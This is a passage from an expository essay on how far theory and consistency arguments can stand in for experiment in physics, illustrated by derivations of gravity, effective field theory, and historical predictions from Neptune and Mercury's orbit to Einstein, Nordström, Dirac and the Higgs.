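Consistency also determines whether the electric and gravitational forces attract or repel. In *How Special Relativity Determines the Signs of the Nonrelativistic Coulomb and Newtonian Forces* (2004), Deser links the observed signs of these forces to the stability of photons and gravitons. Free photons and gravitons can have positive energy only if like charges repel and masses attract.

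Several independent derivations agree on the main result. *Spin-2 gauge theories and perturbative gauge invariance* starts from the consistency of the quantum theory and finds the same three-graviton interaction as in Einstein's theory, apart from terms with no physical effect. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014), a review, calls Einstein's gravity the unique low-energy theory of an interacting massless particle of this kind. *Nonstandard spin 2 field theory* disagrees in part, finding "several uneasy features" in Deser's construction. Deser himself mentions that the result can be avoided by giving up locality, the principle that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. The uniqueness is also limited to low energies, because one can add terms with more derivatives of the field without contradiction, and these become important at very short distances.

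### Other forces, and charges that have to cancel

A single massless spin-1 particle leads to Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Photons carry no electric charge, so the field doesn't have to be its own source and the equations stay simple.

If there are several massless spin-1 particles, and the force they carry can turn one into another, then the particles carry the charge of their own force. Deser's contradiction returns, because charge can pass from matter to the field, so the charge of matter alone is no longer conserved. Adding the field's own charge to the source removes the contradiction, and again one extra term is enough. The result is Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills had published in 1954 and which now describes the strong nuclear force.

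Deser notes that the argument isn't compelling for spin-1 particles with mass, because a mass term in the equation can absorb the charge that matter loses. The carriers of the weak nuclear force are heavy, and physicists had to add the Higgs field to fit them into a Yang–Mills theory.

Consistency also leaves much more open for spin-1 particles than for gravity. Deser works through an example with three of them, while the strong force has eight. Infinitely many other sets would be just as consistent, and physicists had to find out from experiments which sets occur in nature.

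Quantum theory then restricts which matter these forces can act on. A symmetry of the classical equations can fail once quantum effects are included, a failure called an anomaly. If the symmetry behind charge conservation has an anomaly, the theory contradicts itself. Each kind of particle contributes to this anomaly by an amount that depends on its charges, so in a consistent theory the contributions must add up to zero.

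In the Standard Model they do. Its matter particles come in three families. The lightest family contains the up quark, with a charge of 2/3, the down quark, with −1/3, the electron, with −1, and a neutrino, with no charge. Each quark comes in three versions, called colours. One of the conditions is that the charges of the particles that feel the weak force add up to zero, and they do so only because the quarks make up for the electron:

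3 × (2/3 − 1/3) + (0 − 1) = 0

Given which particles are in a family and how the strong and weak forces act on them, the full set of consistency conditions almost fixes the ratios of their electric charges. This explains why the proton's charge exactly cancels the electron's, making hydrogen atoms neutral. The explanation is weaker if, as many physicists suspect, there is also a neutrino unaffected by the strong and weak forces, because a range of charges would then satisfy the conditions.

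Anomalies cancel separately within each family, so the cancellation does not determine how many families there are. Theorists could not have used it to infer the third family, but once experimenters found members of that family in the 1970s, they could infer that its missing quark, the top, should exist too. Anomaly cancellation later helped draw many physicists to string theory, where they hoped it would determine far more.

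### What somebody had to measure

All of these results start from quantum mechanics and special relativity, which physicists arrived at through experiments. In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), the condensed matter theorists Robert Laughlin and David Pines wonder whether anyone would have discovered quantum mechanics if there were no hydrogen atom. Methane obeys the same laws, but its behaviour is much too complicated to reveal them, and webcam footage of an apple would be even less useful.

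The existence of a massless spin-2 particle is another empirical input. Gravity reaches across the solar system, so its carrier must have no mass or almost none. Gravity also attracts, which rules out spin 1, because a spin-1 carrier would make like charges repel. But a spin-0 particle can also carry an attractive force. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity with a spin-0 field that agreed with special relativity. In his theory, gravity does not bend light. Three frames of a falling apple would not have distinguished his theory from a spin-2 theory, but astronomers ruled his out when they found that gravity does bend light.

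Weinberg also knew what he was looking for. In *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), the historian and philosopher of physics Sébastien Rivat recounts that Weinberg had been teaching quantum field theory at Berkeley and had started to ask of physical theories "why they actually are true". Weinberg first tried the most obvious kinds of field for the photon and the graviton, but rejected them because the resulting forces faded too quickly with distance to match the observed long-range forces. He then recovered quantum versions of Maxwell's and Einstein's equations in the simplest case. By then general relativity was about fifty years old. The derivation shows that a route existed, but not that somebody who had never heard of general relativity would have taken it.

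Then there are the constants. Deser sets the gravitational constant to 1 in most of his derivation, because the argument goes through in the same way whatever its value is. The Standard Model has 19 free parameters:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Strengths of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces | 3 |
| Masses of the six quarks | 6 |
| Masses of the electron, muon and tau | 3 |
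| How the weak force mixes the quark types | 4 |
| The Higgs particle's mass and the strength of its field in empty space | 2 |
| A possible difference between matter and antimatter in the strong force | 1 |

That count treats neutrinos as massless, but they have mass. Their three masses and four mixing parameters bring the total to 26, and if neutrinos are their own antiparticles, there are two more. Gravity adds Newton's constant and the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe. Edge's *A question no longer* refers to "some two dozen numbers", which is about right. No known consistency argument gives the electron's mass.

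The theorems are conditional, meaning that the conclusion is true if the premises are. A Bayesian reasoner that gives the premises a joint probability of 95 per cent must therefore give the conclusion at least 95 per cent, even if it has no observations of planetary motion. Any evidence for the premises becomes evidence for the conclusion, so a test of special relativity in a particle accelerator bears on how apples fall. Mathematics can thus replace some of the data that a reasoner would otherwise need to choose between theories of gravity, by making use of data from elsewhere.

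No derivation can guarantee in advance that an experiment will come out as expected. If a careful experiment showed two materials falling at different rates, physicists would have to give up one of the derivation's premises or look for an additional force.

### Why low energies hide high ones

Physicists could derive the low-energy form of gravity without knowing what happens at very high energies, because high-energy details have little effect on low-energy measurements.

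The weak force gives a simple example. When particles exchange a heavy carrier of mass *M* at a much lower energy *E*, the amplitude is proportional to

*g*²/(*M*² − *E*²) = (*g*²/*M*²) × (1 + *E*²/*M*² + …)

where *g* is the strength of the coupling. At low energies the experimenter sees only the constant *g*²/*M*². In 1934 Enrico Fermi described radioactive decay with a constant of this sort, about half a century before anyone produced the W particle responsible for it. Plenty of combinations of *g* and *M* give the same constant. The first trace of the W itself is the term *E*²/*M*². In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the energy is about 0.1 GeV (a GeV, or billion electron volts, is roughly the energy in a proton's mass). The W's mass is about 80 GeV, so the effect is around one part in a million.

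In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved that, in a wide class of theories, a heavy particle either changes the values of constants that physicists have to measure anyway or has effects that shrink as the energy falls further below its mass. Physicists call this decoupling. The top quark is one exception. It gets its mass from the Higgs field, and its indirect effects on some measurements grow with its mass, so physicists could estimate that mass before they produced a top quark.

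Decoupling is the basis of effective field theory. An effective field theory is valid up to some energy Λ, and unknown physics at higher energies appears in it only as small corrections. The equations contain infinitely many terms, but most are divided by powers of Λ. The physicist Sean Carroll explains this in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) by counting units. Every term must have units of energy to the fourth power, so a term that multiplies six fields together must be divided by Λ². The largest corrections are typically of order (*E*/Λ)², where *E* is the energy of the process being studied.

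The most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, collides protons at about 10⁴ GeV. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV. The expected correction is

(10⁴/10¹⁹)² = 10⁻³⁰

Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting a relative effect of 10⁻³⁰ would take around 10⁶⁰ collisions. At a billion collisions a second, that would take more than 10³³ times the present age of the universe. The figure of 10⁻³⁰ is itself an overestimate, because each proton's energy is shared among many smaller particles. Carroll puts the energy that physicists have really explored in individual particle collisions at about 100 GeV, which gives 10⁻³⁴. For the visible light that reaches a webcam, the figure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

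Two theories of quantum gravity that both reduce to general relativity and the Standard Model at low energies give almost exactly the same likelihood to every ordinary measurement. A superintelligence cannot get around this by thinking harder about the same data. This is another case of underdetermination, but one that physicists can quantify.

The same smallness makes general relativity robust. Rivat describes Weinberg's results as low-energy theorems, which hold whatever gravity is like at high energies, as long as it produces gravitons at low energies. According to Carroll, the fundamental theory might contain strings or a grid of separate points instead of smooth space and still look like an ordinary quantum field theory at large distances. Weinberg called this a folk theorem because nobody has proved it rigorously. Carroll adds that the arguments for it do not cover very strong fields,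 such as those of black holes.

Every crystal carries sound waves, whatever atoms it consists of, so someone who studies only long-wavelength sound learns very little about the atoms. Laughlin and Pines think we may be in the same position with respect to the universe. If so, even features of the Standard Model that look deep might, like those sound waves, carry few clues about what lies underneath.

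This does not apply equally to all new physics. New particles at 10⁵ GeV would produce a correction of about 1 per cent at 10⁴ GeV, which precise measurements can often detect. The estimates also assume that the number in front of each correction is roughly 1, which Carroll calls a "natural" expectation. This assumption holds in cases where physicists know the deeper theory and can check, but it isn't a theorem.

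Much smaller effects can be detected if the known theory forbids a process, because it then predicts no events that could mask them. The Standard Model predicts no measurable proton decay. Many theories with new particles at around 10¹⁶ GeV do allow it, at a rate of roughly *m*⁵/*M*⁴, where *m* is the proton's mass and *M* is the mass of the new particles. This gives a lifetime of about 3 × 10³² years, although numerical factors can make it a thousand times longer. A 50,000-tonne tank of water contains about 1.7 × 10³⁴ protons, so with the shorter lifetime more than fifty would decay every year. One clear event would overturn the Standard Model's prediction, but searches have so far found none.

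Neutrino masses are a milder case. The original Standard Model doesn't allow them, and the simplest term that produces them has only one power of Λ in the denominator. If Λ is 10¹⁵ GeV, the masses would be around 0.06 electron volts, close to what experiments suggest. Physicists needed large underground detectors to get this hint about energies a hundred billion times higher than the collider's.

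Gravity is an exception. Its strength between two protons is only about 10⁻³⁸, the square of the ratio of the proton's mass to the Planck mass. We notice it because the Earth contains more than 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons, and their pulls add up.

### Carroll's case that we know the everyday laws

If new physics at high energies barely affects ordinary matter, physicists may already have all the fundamental laws that ordinary matter obeys, as Carroll claims. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which consists of the Standard Model plus general relativity for weak gravity. Chemical reactions involve a few electron volts per particle and nuclear fusion about 20 million. Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday life at a billion electron volts, and he trusts the Core Theory up to a hundred times that energy.

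He contrasts this with Newton's law of gravity, which included no indication of where it would fail. It might have failed for strong gravity, for weak gravity, at high speeds or for particular materials, and only experiments could show which. An effective field theory comes with an energy up to which it should work. A test in one place therefore supports the theory at similar energies elsewhere, including where nobody has looked.

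The Core Theory could still be missing particles. Carroll addresses this possibility using crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle must be able to annihilate and produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. A collider with enough energy can therefore make any particle that noticeably affects ordinary matter.

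Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for such particles with an earlier collider. They measured how quickly the Z particle, another carrier of the weak force, decays. Every additional kind of particle it can decay into would shorten its life. The result corresponded to 2.984 ± 0.008 types of neutrino, consistent with the three already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly interact at all. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom. Heavier particles could exist, but if there were enough of them around us to matter, astronomers would have noticed their gravity.

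The remaining possibility is an unknown force. Laboratory tests show that any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects of human size. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, the limits allow a force a billion times stronger than gravity. That is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism, and the leftover electric forces between atoms would be much stronger.

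The argument is convincing for the range of conditions Carroll specifies, if one accepts quantum mechanics, relativity and locality. He presents it as good reason for confidence, not as proof. It depends on an enormous amount of experimental work. Without that work, an ideal reasoner would have no grounds for ruling out a fifth force between two brains. Theory lets physicists conclude much more from those experiments than they could from the results alone.

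Carroll suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was the last new particle or force that anyone has put to practical use, and that all new technology since then has come from better ways of handling known particles. If he is right, an AI trying to develop new technology would gain little from new fundamental laws and would instead need to work out what the known ones allow.

### Having the equations without the phenomena

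In *More Is Different* (1972), the American physicist Philip Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that we can reconstruct the world from them. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, he later describes the essay as an attack on naive reductionism and names Weinberg as that view's subtlest and most eloquent defender.

Anderson's first example is ammonia. Chemists describe its molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics do not distinguish this pyramid from its mirror image, so a state that never changes must be an equal mixture of the two. The nitrogen moves back and forth through the triangle about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, does this ten times more slowly. When Anderson wrote, nobody had seen it happen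 in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule made by a living thing keeps its handedness permanently. Anderson challenges the reader to predict ammonia's behaviour from the fundamental laws without first thinking of a pyramid.

In very large systems the new behaviour can be harder to foresee. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. According to Anderson, physicists had every law they needed to explain this for 30 years before they did, even though they already knew from a laboratory discovery in 1911 that superconductors existed.

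Laughlin and Pines write down the equation that governs ordinary matter, which needs only a handful of measured numbers, such as the electron's mass and charge, but point out that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. If describing one particle takes *N* numbers, describing *k* particles takes *N*ᵏ. With a thousand numbers for one particle, ten particles take 10³⁰ and a hundred take 10³⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Physicists have approximate methods, but they choose and adjust them by comparing the results with experiments. Laughlin and Pines argue that these methods are therefore least reliable for new kinds of behaviour, where there are no experimental results to compare with. They list notorious failures, including the phases of liquid helium-3 and the behaviour of high-temperature superconductors.

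They conclude that someone locked in a room with the equations could not work out the rules of large-scale behaviour without experiments. This is surely right for an ordinary physicist, but their evidence does not establish it for every possible reasoner. A conventional computer cannot store a complete description of a hundred particles, but people usually want only a few properties of a material. A quantum computer could also hold the complete description in a number of quantum bits proportional to the number of particles, although finding the answer might still take too long. On the other side, programs such as AlphaFold now predict the shapes of proteins well, but they learned to do so from a large archive of structures measured in laboratories rather than from the equations.

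Carroll's view is compatible with his opponents' on the main point, since he also says that understanding particles is little help with psychology or economics. For a superintelligence, the important disagreement is over whether the obstacle is a lack of data or a lack of ideas and computing power. Superconductivity suggests that it is ideas and computing power, at least for explaining a phenomenon that has already been discovered. Physicists had the laws and the measurements for three decades before they explained it, and a better reasoner might have needed much less time. It is harder to say whether such a reasoner would have predicted superconductivity before anyone had observed it. The high-temperature superconductors that Laughlin and Pines discuss were also discovered by accident, some sixty years after physicists had the equation.

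## Historical cases in which theory ran ahead of experiment

In some discoveries, unlike that of superconductivity, theorists calculated that a planet, particle or wave should exist before observers found it. These cases are the best historical evidence that thought can partly substitute for experiment. But all the predictions started from data that other people had collected, and theorists have used much the same methods to predict things that do not exist.

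### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where this planet would have to be, as did John Couch Adams in England. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched for it from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. Le Verrier had some luck, because he overestimated the planet's distance from the Sun (about 36 times the Earth's, rather than 30) at a time when the error made little difference to where Galle had to look.

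In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly round the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier found another 38 that the planets did not explain, which later astronomers corrected to 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a small black disc cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as a new planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and a few thought they had seen it, but it does not exist.

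For both Neptune and Vulcan, data had revealed an anomaly, and Le Verrier used mathematics to propose an unseen planet that would explain it. Only observation could show that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not. If anything, his success with Neptune made Vulcan more credible.

Two American astronomers, Asaph Hall and Simon Newcomb, tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the law of gravity. They supposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + ε, for some tiny ε. An orbit under such a law advances by about πε radians per revolution, so an ε of 0.00000016 accounts for Mercury's unexplained advance of 43 arcseconds per century. Big Think notes that the change would not have upset the orbits of the other planets. But it would have turned the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, and by 1903 astronomers understood the Moon's motion well enough to rule this out.

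### Einstein and falling bodies

Einstein hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, but he started work on general relativity from the equal fall of all bodies, which Galileo and Newton already knew. In Newton's mechanics, bodies fall equally because two kinds of mass happen to be proportional. Inertial mass determines how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös compared them by hanging weights of different materials from a beam on a thin wire. Gravity acts on gravitational mass, while the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation acts on inertial mass, so the beam would twist if the ratio differed between materials. By 1889 Eötvös had found no difference to about one part in 20 million.

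In 1907 Einstein tried to bring Newton's law of gravity into line with special relativity. The historian of physics John Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, reconstructs the attempt. In the most obvious version, a body moving sideways at speed *v* falls with an acceleration of

*g*(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

instead of *g*. The molecules of a hot gas move faster than those of a cold one, so the hot gas would fall more slowly. Einstein thought that this contradicted the equal fall of all bodies, and he gave up the whole approach.

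Einstein could not have learned this from an experiment on a gas. Air molecules move at about 500 metres per second, so the effect is around three parts in a trillion, more than ten thousand times too small for Eötvös's balance to detect. Einstein later recalled that he had no serious doubts that the law was exact, and that he had probably learned of Eötvös's experiments only afterwards. Treating a roughly tested law as exact proved fruitful, although Norton calls his rejection of the alternatives hasty, because other physicists soon found theories that obeyed both special relativity and the law.

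Einstein assumed that a laboratory at rest in a uniform gravitational field is equivalent in every respect to one accelerating through empty space. People inside the accelerating laboratory would see a beam of light curve as it crossed the room, so gravity should bend light too. He also deduced that clocks run more slowly where gravity is stronger, though nobody had yet observed either effect.

Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, contrasts general relativity with special relativity, which Einstein found by working out what was already implicit in the data on electricity and magnetism. For gravity, the equal fall of bodies was perhaps his most important empirical guide, and his other famous guides were philosophical. He wanted all motion to be relative and a body's inertia to come from the other masses in the universe. Neither idea holds in the finished theory. Norton argues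 that more mundane requirements kept Einstein on track, above all the conservation of energy and momentum. Einstein refused to give up this law, which summarised a great deal of earlier experiment, when it clashed with his principles.

### The three years between the right equations and the theory

In 1912 Einstein turned for help to Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate, who introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces. Einstein now needed field equations, which specify how matter curves spacetime. They had to conserve energy and momentum, and to reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. He also wanted them to keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, describes two approaches Einstein used in a notebook. He either wrote down an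 expression that met the physical requirements and checked whether it was covariant, or took a covariant expression from the mathematics and checked whether it met the physical requirements.

One page of Einstein's Zurich notebook contains the equations with which he would begin his final series of papers on general relativity three years later, in 1915. He rejected them because he wrongly believed that they failed the physical tests. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. These met the physical requirements, but they were not generally covariant.

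That same month Einstein and Michele Besso calculated how fast Mercury's perihelion should advance under the *Entwurf* theory. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) follows the calculation through some fifty pages of notes. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds per century, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. The correct result was 18 arcseconds, while astronomers put the advance that Newtonian theory left unexplained at 45 ± 5.

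Einstein kept quiet about the result of 18 arcseconds and went on with the theory. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since a result of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, whereas 18 was disappointing. Other causes might have accounted for the rest, and Einstein and Besso did look at the Sun's rotation, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. No other theory did better, as Norton points out, and an anomaly that rival theories share is weak evidence against any one of them.

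Einstein abandoned the *Entwurf* theory in the autumn of 1915 for other reasons as well. He found that it did not treat rotation as relative, which was one of his main aims, and that his proof that its equations were the only possible ones was invalid. He then sent the Prussian Academy a paper on each of four consecutive Thursdays in November. The first returned to the equations from the notebook, and the second made them generally covariant using a dubious assumption about matter. The third, on 18 November, dealt with Mercury. The fourth, on 25 November, replaced the assumption with an extra term and gave the equations in their final form.

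According to general relativity, a planet's perihelion advances in each orbit by an additional

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)] radians

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. If the astronomers' ±5 is a standard error and errors follow a bell curve, the observed 45 is about two million times as likely under general relativity as under the *Entwurf* theory.

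Astronomers had known about the missing 43 arcseconds for decades, and philosophers have long argued over whether a theory gains support from facts its inventor already knew. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) discusses Mercury as an example. The usual worry is that theorists can adjust a theory until it fits. Einstein had nothing to adjust, because every number in the formula came from other measurements. But he cited the *Entwurf* theory's prediction of only 18 arcseconds as one reason for abandoning it, so the Mercury data had some influence on which theory he ended up with.

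Historians disagree about how much mathematics contributed to Einstein's discovery of the field equations of general relativity. In Norton's account, Einstein had put physical arguments first in 1913 but deliberately let the mathematics lead him in 1915. Einstein told Besso that the most obvious equations had been right all along, and he came to believe that neglecting mathematical simplicity had cost him three years. In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) argue that he also had a physical route to the same equations, which was to keep most of the structure of the *Entwurf* theory and change only its definition of the gravitational field. Einstein called this change the key to the solution. They find no conclusive evidence of which route came first, but he needed both, because the mathematics ensured covariance and the physics ensured that energy was conserved. The extra term in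 the last of his November 1915 papers supports their view, since energy conservation gave him an independent argument for it.

The German mathematician David Hilbert took a much more mathematical approach to the same problem. He presented his equations in Göttingen on 20 November, five days before Einstein's final paper. Historians later found the printer's proofs, in which Hilbert still restricted the choice of coordinates, as Einstein had done in the *Entwurf* theory. He removed the restriction before publication. Norton adds that the proofs do contain the recipe for the right equations. But Hilbert had started from Einstein's physics, which he had heard Einstein lecture on that summer.

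By the end of 1912 Einstein had all the data he would use, and he had nearly the right equations in his notebook. Mistakes in reasoning delayed the final equations. A better reasoner could have avoided most of the delay, so the episode supports Yudkowsky's view that people get much less out of their evidence than they could. But Einstein's evidence was much richer than three frames of video. It included special relativity, Newton's law with its measured constant, and many years of careful records of Mercury's position.

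### Nordström's consistent rival

In 1913, Einstein and Gunnar Nordström each had a relativistic theory of gravity. Nordström's spin-0 theory was simpler in some respects. *Similitude and Scalar Gravity*, a 2026 abstract from the ESHS/HSS Annual Meeting, calls it the first consistent relativistic theory of gravitation.

Nordström made his theory consistent by answering a series of objections, many of them from Einstein. One was that the theory would allow a machine to produce energy from nothing, because it made a rod under tension weigh more than a relaxed one. Somebody could lower a tensed rod between two vertical rails, relax it and raise it again, and would get more work from lowering it than they needed to raise it. The solution was to have all objects expand as they descend. The rails then have to spread apart to make room for the rod, and the extra work goes into the forces that keep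 it under tension. Norton thinks this solution may well have been Einstein's idea.

In 1914 Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory was also about curved spacetime. Its field equation is

*R* = *kT*

where *R* is a single number describing the curvature at a point, *T* is a single number describing the matter there, and *k* is a constant. General relativity has ten such equations. Einstein and Fokker were pleased that they could derive Nordström's theory from the constancy of the speed of light "through purely formal considerations". So one could reach the wrong theory by an elegant mathematical route too, and anyone who preferred the simplest relativistic theory of gravity might well have chosen it. Norton adds that Einstein's own theory of 1912 would have turned into Nordström's if he had known a recent result about bodies under stress.

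Observation separated the theories:

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0 or 0.87, depending on whether light has weight |
| Nordström (1913) | −7 | 0 |
| *Entwurf* (1913) | 18 | 0.84 |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 | 1.75 |

Nordström's theory predicted that Mercury's perihelion would move backwards. Besso calculated the rate, according to BioEd Online's *Einstein was no lone genius*. It differs from the observed 45 arcseconds per century by more than ten times the error, so the data that counted against the theory existed before the theory did. Physicists didn't treat those data as decisive. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume* describes the theory as a serious competitor at a time when there were no measurements of light bending, and Physics Today's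 *The amiable Einstein and Nordström* reports that Einstein presented it as a viable alternative in a lecture in Vienna. As late as 1914, Nordström wrote that his planetary orbits agreed very well with experience. Some astronomers blamed Mercury's behaviour on dust near the Sun. Physicists expected other theories to produce the right number only after general relativity had done so.

The bending of light was a new test. In 1911 Einstein had predicted about half the correct amount. A German expedition went to Russia to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. Good photographs would probably have counted against Einstein. By the eclipse of 29 May 1919 he had the final theory, and British astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa.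 They measured a deflection of 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds at Sobral and 1.61 ± 0.30 at Príncipe. Another telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, but they discounted that result because the images were out of focus.

These results ruled out the prediction of Nordström's theory that gravity does not bend light. In 1921 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli described the theory as logically unobjectionable but in conflict with experiment. Einstein gave such tests less weight in later life, and wrote in 1952 that his equations would be convincing even without the bending of light or the motion of Mercury. This is hard to accept given his own experience in 1913, when he had two respectable theories and both were wrong.

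### Particles and waves that theorists predicted

In 1928 the English physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. Relativity connects a particle's energy *E* with its momentum *p* and mass *m*:

*E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴

For a free electron, Dirac's equation gives a negative energy for every positive one, and in quantum mechanics an electron could drop from a positive energy to a negative one. To prevent this, Dirac supposed that other electrons already occupy all the negative-energy states. An empty place among them would behave like a particle with a positive charge. He hoped at first that these holes were protons, but other physicists objected that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is over 1,800 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac accepted that the holes would be a new kind of particle. Carl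 Anderson found this particle, now called the positron, in cosmic rays in 1932. He had not set out to test Dirac's idea.

Dirac's mathematics suggested a new particle that nobody had noticed in the data. But it relied on quantum mechanics and special relativity, which were already well supported by experiment, and on the electron's measured charge, mass and spin. The main delay on the theoretical side was Dirac's reluctance to propose a new particle.

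Pauli predicted the neutrino from an anomaly, as astronomers had predicted Neptune. In beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, a nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy and emits an electron, but the electrons come out with a range of energies, on average well below that amount. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the total heat from a radioactive sample and showed that the missing energy was not ending up somewhere in their apparatus. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the exact conservation of energy. Pauli suggested in a letter of 4 December 1930 that a light, neutral particle was carrying the energy away unseen. Physicists had faced the same choice between an unseen object and a change in the laws when they tried to explain Mercury's orbit, which did require a change in the laws. Pauli's particle turned out to exist, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines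 detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956.

In 1964 three groups of theorists showed how a field that fills empty space could give mass to the carriers of a force without spoiling the theory's symmetry. Peter Higgs, who was working alone, pointed out that the field should have an associated particle, now called the Higgs. Weinberg built the idea into a theory of the weak force in 1967, and experimenters found that theory's heavy carriers, the W and Z particles, in 1983. The theory did not predict the Higgs particle's own mass. But without the Higgs or some substitute, the calculated probability of certain collisions between W particles rises above 100 per cent at around 1,000 GeV. Theorists could therefore promise that a collider exploring those energies would find something, but not that it would be the Higgs, because there were rival theories without one. Physicists at the Large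 Hadron Collider announced the discovery on 4 July 2012 and put the mass at about 125 GeV.

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, soon after completing general relativity. In 1936 he and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper claiming that the waves did not exist, but Einstein changed its conclusion after learning of a mistake in the argument. Working out what known equations imply can be difficult even for the person who found them. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars orbiting each other. Later measurements showed that the orbit was shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts for a system losing energy to gravitational waves. On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a wave directly. It changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

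The wave came from the merger of two black holes, about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. General relativity predicts the shape of the signal from such a merger, but astronomers needed observations to learn how common such pairs are. Many had expected LIGO to detect lighter objects first.

### Predictions that failed

Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe expedition, later tried to derive the constants of physics by reasoning alone. His best-known target was the fine-structure constant, a measure of the strength of the electromagnetic force. It has no units, and its inverse is close to 137. In 1929 Eddington argued that the inverse must be a whole number equal to the number of independent entries in a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns:

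16 × 17 / 2 = 136

Arthur Eddington's theory gave 136 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, and when measurements pointed to 137, he found a reason to add one. The modern value is 137.036. A randomly chosen number has about a 7 per cent chance of lying that close to a whole number, so the coincidence was not very remarkable. In 1931 three young physicists published a parody that derived 137 from the temperature of absolute zero in degrees Celsius, and the journal printed it as a serious paper. Eddington kept working on his theory until he died in 1944.

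Einstein spent about thirty years searching for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, though he had once warned against working this way. In 1912 he complained that the German physicist Max Abraham's theory of gravity was "created out of thin air", from nothing but mathematical beauty, and admitted that it had fooled him for two weeks. In 1918 he praised Hermann Weyl's unified theory as a stroke of genius but rejected it on physical grounds. In Weyl's theory a clock's rate depends on where it has been, so atoms of the same element with different histories would emit light of different frequencies, and spectra would not have the sharp lines we observe. The theory was wrong, but its mathematics later became central to theories of the other forces.

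In 1933 Einstein told an audience in Oxford that purely mathematical constructions could lead physicists to the laws of nature, although experience remained the test. Norton traces this view to what Einstein thought he had learned in November 1915. Janssen and Renn consider his later account of those weeks highly misleading, and suggest that it served to justify his unified theories. If they are right, Einstein spent decades following a method partly because he misremembered how he had discovered general relativity. His unified theories also left out the strong and weak nuclear forces, which physicists discovered through experiments while he was working, and which he could not have inferred from the equations for gravity and electromagnetism.

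Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force, with SU(5) as its symmetry. Their theory would explain why the proton and the electron have opposite charges of the same size. It also places quarks and electrons in the same groups, so quarks can turn into electrons or positrons and protons can decay. Theorists used the measured strengths of the three forces to estimate that new particles would appear at around 10¹⁵ GeV and that a proton would live for at most about 10³¹ years.

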